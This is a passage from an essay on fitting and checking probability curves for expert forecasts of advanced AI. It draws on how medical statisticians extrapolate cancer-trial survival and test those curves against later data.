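A full Sheffield workshop is impractical for a large survey. The urine-test study gives four to eight as the usual number of experts per workshop, so the 2,778 people who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey would have needed roughly 350 to 700 workshops. Wilson and colleagues say a workshop typically takes days if the experts have to consider several quantities.

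They describe a cheaper alternative, the probabilistic Delphi method. Experts answer online in their own time, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and revise their own over two or three rounds. This avoids the meeting, but in the standard version the analyst fits the curves after the final round, so the experts don't see their own curves.

Automatic feedback would take much less work. In *SHELF*, O'Hagan points to MATCH, an online tool that redraws the fitted curve as the user changes the judgements. A survey could do the same once a respondent has typed three numbers. Most people in the 2023 survey gave dates for at least five milestones. If checking each curve took half a minute, feedback would add two or three minutes per person, or about 116 hours over the whole sample. Some respondents would probably give up before the end.

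Revised answers would also be hard to compare with answers from earlier rounds. The survey could solve this by recording each person's first answers before showing the curve, using these first answers for the historical series, and reporting the revisions separately.

It could test for deference at the same time by randomly choosing which family each respondent sees. For full automation of labour, half the people who answered 2% and 10% might see the Weibull curve, with a median of 2165, and the other half the lognormal, with a median of 2252. If nearly everyone in both groups accepted the curve they were shown, their agreement would not be evidence for either date.

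## Survival extrapolation in medicine: fitted tails checked against later data

Experts can say whether they accept a tail fitted to their forecasts about advanced AI, but nobody can yet check it against events. Medical statisticians can sometimes make that check. They fit similar curves to data from clinical trials that end while many patients are still alive, extrapolate by years or decades, and may later learn how long those patients lived. In one cancer trial, all twelve curves fitted to the early data predicted too few survivors at three years. In a larger trial, only one type of model came close to the observed survival in both groups of patients.

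### From a trial to a lifetime

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for, partly by comparing a drug's cost with the extra life it gives patients. For this it needs mean survival, which is the area under the survival curve:

$$\text{mean survival}=\int_0^\infty S(t)\,dt$$

Here $S(t)=1-F(t)$ is the probability of being alive at time $t$. Unlike the median, which is the time when $S(t)$ falls to 50%, the mean depends on the whole tail, including the years after the trial ends. *Prevalence of Immature Survival Data for Anti-Cancer Drugs* (Gibbons and Latimer, 2024) reports that 41% of NICE's decisions on single cancer treatments between 2015 and 2017 relied on trials with too little follow-up.

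*NICE DSU Technical Support Document 14* (Latimer, 2011), written for the Decision Support Unit, which advises NICE on methods, describes the usual procedure. The analyst considers six families: the exponential, Weibull, Gompertz, log-logistic, lognormal and generalised gamma. A plot of the observed hazard rate usually rules some of them out. The analyst compares how well the rest fit the trial, then uses patient registries, older trials and clinicians' opinions to judge whether their tails are plausible. For example, if a registry shows that 10% of similar patients survive for five years, a curve that gives 0% or 40% is probably wrong.

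Latimer recommended this after reviewing 45 NICE appraisals of cancer treatments. Of the 32 that fitted a parametric curve, 17 tried more than one family, and none fully justified its choice. Some analysts had only looked at whether the curve followed the data.

Sometimes none of the six distributions is flexible enough. Rutherford, Lambert and colleagues (2020), in *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 21*, describe how the death rate in a cancer trial can change direction several times. Patients have to be fairly fit to join, so few die at first. The rate then rises as the disease progresses, falls once the sickest patients have died, and eventually rises again with old age. The exponential's death rate is constant, the Weibull and Gompertz rates move in only one direction, and the other three can change direction at most once.

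### Three-year survival, predicted after one year

Avelumab is an immunotherapy, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer. The JAVELIN Merkel 200 trial gave it to 88 people with metastatic Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare skin cancer, who had already had other treatment. In Europe, half of such patients on second-line chemotherapy had died within about five months, so earlier data offered little guide to how long anyone might live on the new drug.

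The trial's organisers had planned four data cuts, or snapshots of the results, once every patient had been followed for at least 12, 18, 24 and 36 months. In *Evaluation of survival extrapolation in immuno-oncology using multiple pre-planned data cuts*, Bullement, Willis and colleagues (2020) fitted curves to each cut and compared predictions from the earlier cuts with the results in the last. The hazard seemed to rise and then fall, so they rejected the exponential, Weibull and Gompertz distributions without extrapolating them. The gamma distribution that AI Impacts used can't produce a hazard of that shape either.

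This left the lognormal, log-logistic and generalised gamma, and nine more flexible curves called splines. On the scale that turns a log-logistic curve into a straight line, a spline can bend smoothly around one or more chosen points, called knots, but it becomes straight again after the last one. The predictions for survival at 36 months were:

| Curve | From the 12-month cut | From the 18-month cut | From the 24-month cut |
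|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 20.6% | 22.3% | 24.7% |
| Lognormal | 21.9% | 23.4% | 26.1% |
| Log-logistic spline, one knot | 25.5% | 27.0% | 30.1% |
| Observed | 32.1% | 32.1% | 32.1% |

The lognormal had the best fit statistics at 12 months. Its survival estimate was within 0.3 percentage points at that date but more than 10 points too low two years later. The one-knot spline had slightly worse fit statistics but made the best prediction of the twelve, which was still 6.6 points too low. The predictions of the generalised gamma and the other splines all fell between those of the log-logistic and the one-knot spline.

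The trial was so small that 10 points is only nine people. About 46 patients were alive at 12 months, and the lognormal implied that about 19 of them would reach 36 months, but about 28 did. Chance may explain part of the gap but would rarely produce all of it. Even when fitted to the 36-month cut, the lognormal did not match the data closely, giving 29.8%.

The first data cut contained a hint of the problem. Patients who had joined early enough to have more than 12 months of follow-up provided a preliminary estimate of 38.4% for survival at 24 months. The fitted curves gave 30% to 34%, and the eventual figure was 35.8%. Few patients had reached 24 months, so they had little influence on the fit.

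How much the error matters depends on what the fitted curve is used for. Over the first 36 months, the lognormal underestimated average time alive by 0.9 months out of 17.5. Bullement and colleagues calculate that an error of about one month would add roughly £1,000 to the drug's cost per year of healthy life. An error in the years after month 36 would add more, because a patient who is alive then may live for decades.

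### What a fit statistic scores

The best-known fit statistic is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

$$\text{AIC}=2k-2\ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $L$ is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the curve. A lower AIC is better. In the 12-month cut, the lognormal scored 377.7 and the one-knot spline 379.3. The spline's slightly closer fit lowered its score by 0.4 points relative to the lognormal's, but it has three parameters rather than two, and the extra one adds 2 points. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 2 or less is no reason to reject the model with the higher AIC, so the lognormal's 1.6-point advantage meant very little.

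A larger margin wouldn't have said much about the tail either, because of what goes into the likelihood:

$$\ln L=\sum_{\text{died}}\ln f(t_i)+\sum_{\text{alive}}\ln S(c_i)$$

A patient who died at time $t_i$ contributes the density at that time to the likelihood, and a patient last known to be alive at time $c_i$ contributes the probability of surviving at least that long. The likelihood has no term for anything after the longest follow-up, so two curves that are identical up to that point and have the same number of parameters have the same AIC, even if everybody dies in the following year under one and nobody does under the other.

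AIC estimates how well a curve would predict another trial of the same length, not survival beyond that period. People may trust it for extrapolation because it rewards prediction. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, penalizes each parameter more heavily but is calculated from the same period. In the avelumab trial, the lognormal was still the best curve by BIC at 24 months, when the one-knot spline had become the best by AIC.

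The observed survival figures leave long-term survival uncertain even after three years. Of the patients alive at the start of the second year, about 31% died during it. In the third year the proportion was about 10%. If deaths continued at 10% a year, roughly 15% of the original patients would be alive at ten years. If none of the remaining patients died of the cancer, the figure would be not far below 32%. The survival curves for these two cases could be identical over the first three years.

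Latimer allows one exception, for long trials in which most patients have died. A distribution family that fits such a trial well may also extrapolate well, and little is left to extrapolate.

Splines nearly always fit the observed period well, but extrapolating from them needs particular care. Rutherford and colleagues warn that the tail continues in a straight line on the transformed scale, and its slope may depend on a few deaths near the end of the observed period. The survival curve can then flatten so much that it predicts a lower death rate for cancer patients than for the general population. The number of knots barely affects the curve within the observed period, provided there are enough, but it can greatly affect the extrapolation.

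### A larger trial

CheckMate-649 tested nivolumab, another immunotherapy, in advanced stomach and oesophageal cancer. Latimer, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *An Evaluation of an Algorithm for the Selection of Flexible Survival Models*, studied the patients whose tumours had higher levels of a protein that the drug's target binds to. Nivolumab with chemotherapy was given to 473 of them, and chemotherapy alone to 482. Of all these patients, 70% had died by the first data cut, with at least 12 months of follow-up, and 86% had died by the 48-month cut.

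The team followed a published procedure for choosing among models and fitted all the candidates to the first cut. The hazard again rose and then fell, which eliminated the exponential, Weibull and Gompertz. At four years, 17.2% of the nivolumab group were alive (95% confidence interval 13.9% to 20.7%), as were 7.9% of the chemotherapy group (5.6% to 10.6%). The early predictions compared with those intervals as follows:

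| Model | Four-year prediction |
|---|---|
| Generalised gamma | Too low for both groups |
| Lognormal, log-logistic | Inside the interval for one group |
| Splines | Inside the interval for one group |
| Mixture cure models | Inside the interval for one group |
| Non-mixture cure models | Inside the interval for both groups |

At the longest follow-up, the lognormal and log-logistic were still within the interval for chemotherapy, the familiar treatment, but no model without a cure component was within it for nivolumab, which had an unusual number of long survivors. NICE most needs the forecast for treatments like nivolumab.

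There are two reasons to be careful with these studies. First, employees of the companies that sell the drugs co-wrote both, and a company benefits when NICE accepts a curve with more long-term survivors. The later deaths are hard to dispute, but the choice of trial and model leaves more room for judgement. Second, both trials tested immunotherapies, where survival is unusually likely to plateau.

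*Comparing Survival Extrapolation within All-Cause and Relative Survival Frameworks* tests a much more varied set of cases, using Swedish registry data on patients diagnosed with five cancers between 1981 and 1990, divided into 15 groups by cancer and age. The researchers withheld the data after 2, 3, 5 or 10 years, fitted the six standard families and three splines, and compared the results with follow-up to 2020. The splines generally predicted ten-year survival better. *More Data, More Flexibility?*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports a similar problem with a lung cancer drug that isn't an immunotherapy. The exponential curve used in NICE's appraisal underestimated later survival in both arms of the trial.

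More flexible models don't always predict better, though. In a trial of nivolumab for kidney cancer, a plain log-logistic distribution fitted to early data predicted later survival better than several more complex methods.

### Several families, or their average

The simplest remedy is to publish the results from several families. This at least shows readers that the choice matters, and Latimer and Adler (2022), in *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival*, warn that results can vary widely between models. The range should not be read as a margin of error, because the true value can fall well outside it. In the avelumab trial, the twelve curves from the 12-month cut ran from 20.6% to 25.5%, but the observed figure was 32.1%. The curves agreed with one another because they were all fitted to the same early deaths, so their agreement would have been falsely reassuring.

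Model averaging combines the families into one curve. A common version gives each family a weight based on how far its AIC is above the best one:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-\Delta_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/2}}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the gap in AIC. Bullement and colleagues didn't average their curves, but we can calculate the average from their figures. With the three curves in the table above, the lognormal gets a weight of about 53% and the other two about 24% each, which gives a prediction of 22.4%, barely better than the lognormal alone.

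Any weighted average of the twelve curves would have been at least 6.6 points too low, because an average always lies between the lowest and highest predictions. Averaging protects an analyst from picking the worst family and helps when the families err in different directions, but it can't correct an error they all share. AIC weights are also limited because they are based only on the observed period.

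### Cure models

A cure model allows for patients who will never die of the disease, much as the Forecasting Research Institute's two-part question allows for "never". Cured patients still die of other causes, so the analyst also multiplies by ordinary survival:

$$S(t)=S^{*}(t)\left[c+(1-c)\,S_u(t)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the cured share, $S_u(t)$ is the survival curve for uncured patients, counting only deaths from the disease, and $S^{*}(t)$ is the survival of similar people in the general population, taken from published life tables. This is a mixture cure model. In the non-mixture models that did best in CheckMate-649, the analyst picks a date after which the patients' death rate must equal a background rate. For that background rate, Latimer and colleagues used the general population's death rate, increased by a fixed factor.

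Their success is encouraging, but it depended on that date. The team tried setting it at 7, 10 and 15 years. At the longest follow-up (five years for chemotherapy and six for nivolumab), only the 10-year version was inside the observed interval for both groups. An analyst with only the first data cut could not have known which of the three to choose.

Letting the data determine the cured share worked less well. The lognormal mixture cure model estimated that nobody was cured in either group, while the other mixture cure models generally put ten-year survival above the range the team considered plausible. All the models used the same 955 patients. A minimum follow-up of twelve months evidently provides little information about ten-year survival, even when most patients have already died.

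### Expert judgement as a constraint

The remaining remedy is to ask clinicians how many patients will be alive at a later date, and reject or adjust the curves that don't match their estimates. Before fitting their models, Latimer and colleagues set plausible ranges from earlier trials, registries and expert opinions given during NICE's appraisal. They couldn't collect new opinions because the long-term results were already public.

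The ranges for four-year survival were 3% to 7% with chemotherapy and 6% to 14% with nivolumab. Observed survival was above the range in both cases, at 7.9% and 17.2%. An analyst who strictly enforced the nivolumab range would have rejected any curve that predicted the observed 17.2%. Only a curve that predicted between 13.9% and 14% would have satisfied both that range and the later confidence interval. A range of 5% to 25% would have included the observed figure, but it would have excluded few curves.

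Clinicians expected survival in the avelumab trial to level off. Choosing the one-knot spline over the lognormal on that basis would have cut the error by about a third. However, Bullement and colleagues already had the later data when they made this argument, and Rutherford and colleagues caution that judging plausibility after seeing the curves can introduce personal bias.

Asking experts formally and in advance should reduce that bias. *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 26* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance on how to obtain and report expert judgements about long-term survival. In 2020, Rutherford and colleagues noted that nobody had extensively evaluated formal elicitation for this purpose, so its track record is still short.

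### How far the comparison goes

The medical extrapolations start from much better data than a timeline survey provides. CheckMate-649 had recorded nearly 670 deaths among the patients studied before anyone extrapolated, while a timeline respondent gives three opinions about one event that hasn't happened.

The medical extrapolations were also shorter than those for AI. The avelumab predictions went wrong at three times the minimum follow-up, whereas the 80% year for full automation of labour, 2843, is about 16 times as far from the survey as the last date in the fixed-years form. Medical extrapolations also have a firm limit, because everyone dies eventually and life tables can be used to estimate roughly when. No equivalent table exists for the arrival of advanced AI, which may never happen.

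The early cancer curves underestimated the chance that the event would still not have happened at a late date, because some patients respond to immunotherapy for years. That cause is specific to medicine, so the error is not evidence that gamma curves for advanced AI also have late tails that are too thin.

For expert forecasts too, a close fit to the known points is weak evidence about the tail, as it was in the trials even with hundreds of deaths to fit. Agreement between distribution families isn't much better evidence. Neither trial tests whether experts forecast well. A fitted curve could match a respondent's beliefs about 2150 perfectly and still be wrong because the beliefs are wrong.

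Analysts could copy the design of these studies to test whether a curve reproduces someone's beliefs. They could hide each respondent's 90% date, fit several families of distributions to the 10% and 50% dates, and see which family best predicts the hidden date. For example, a gamma curve through 10% at 5 years and 50% at 20 years puts the 90% date at about 52 years. That is close to the answer of the respondent who said 50, but nearly a century too early for the one who said 150. The fixed-probabilities half of the 2023 AI Impacts survey already contains the answers needed for this test.
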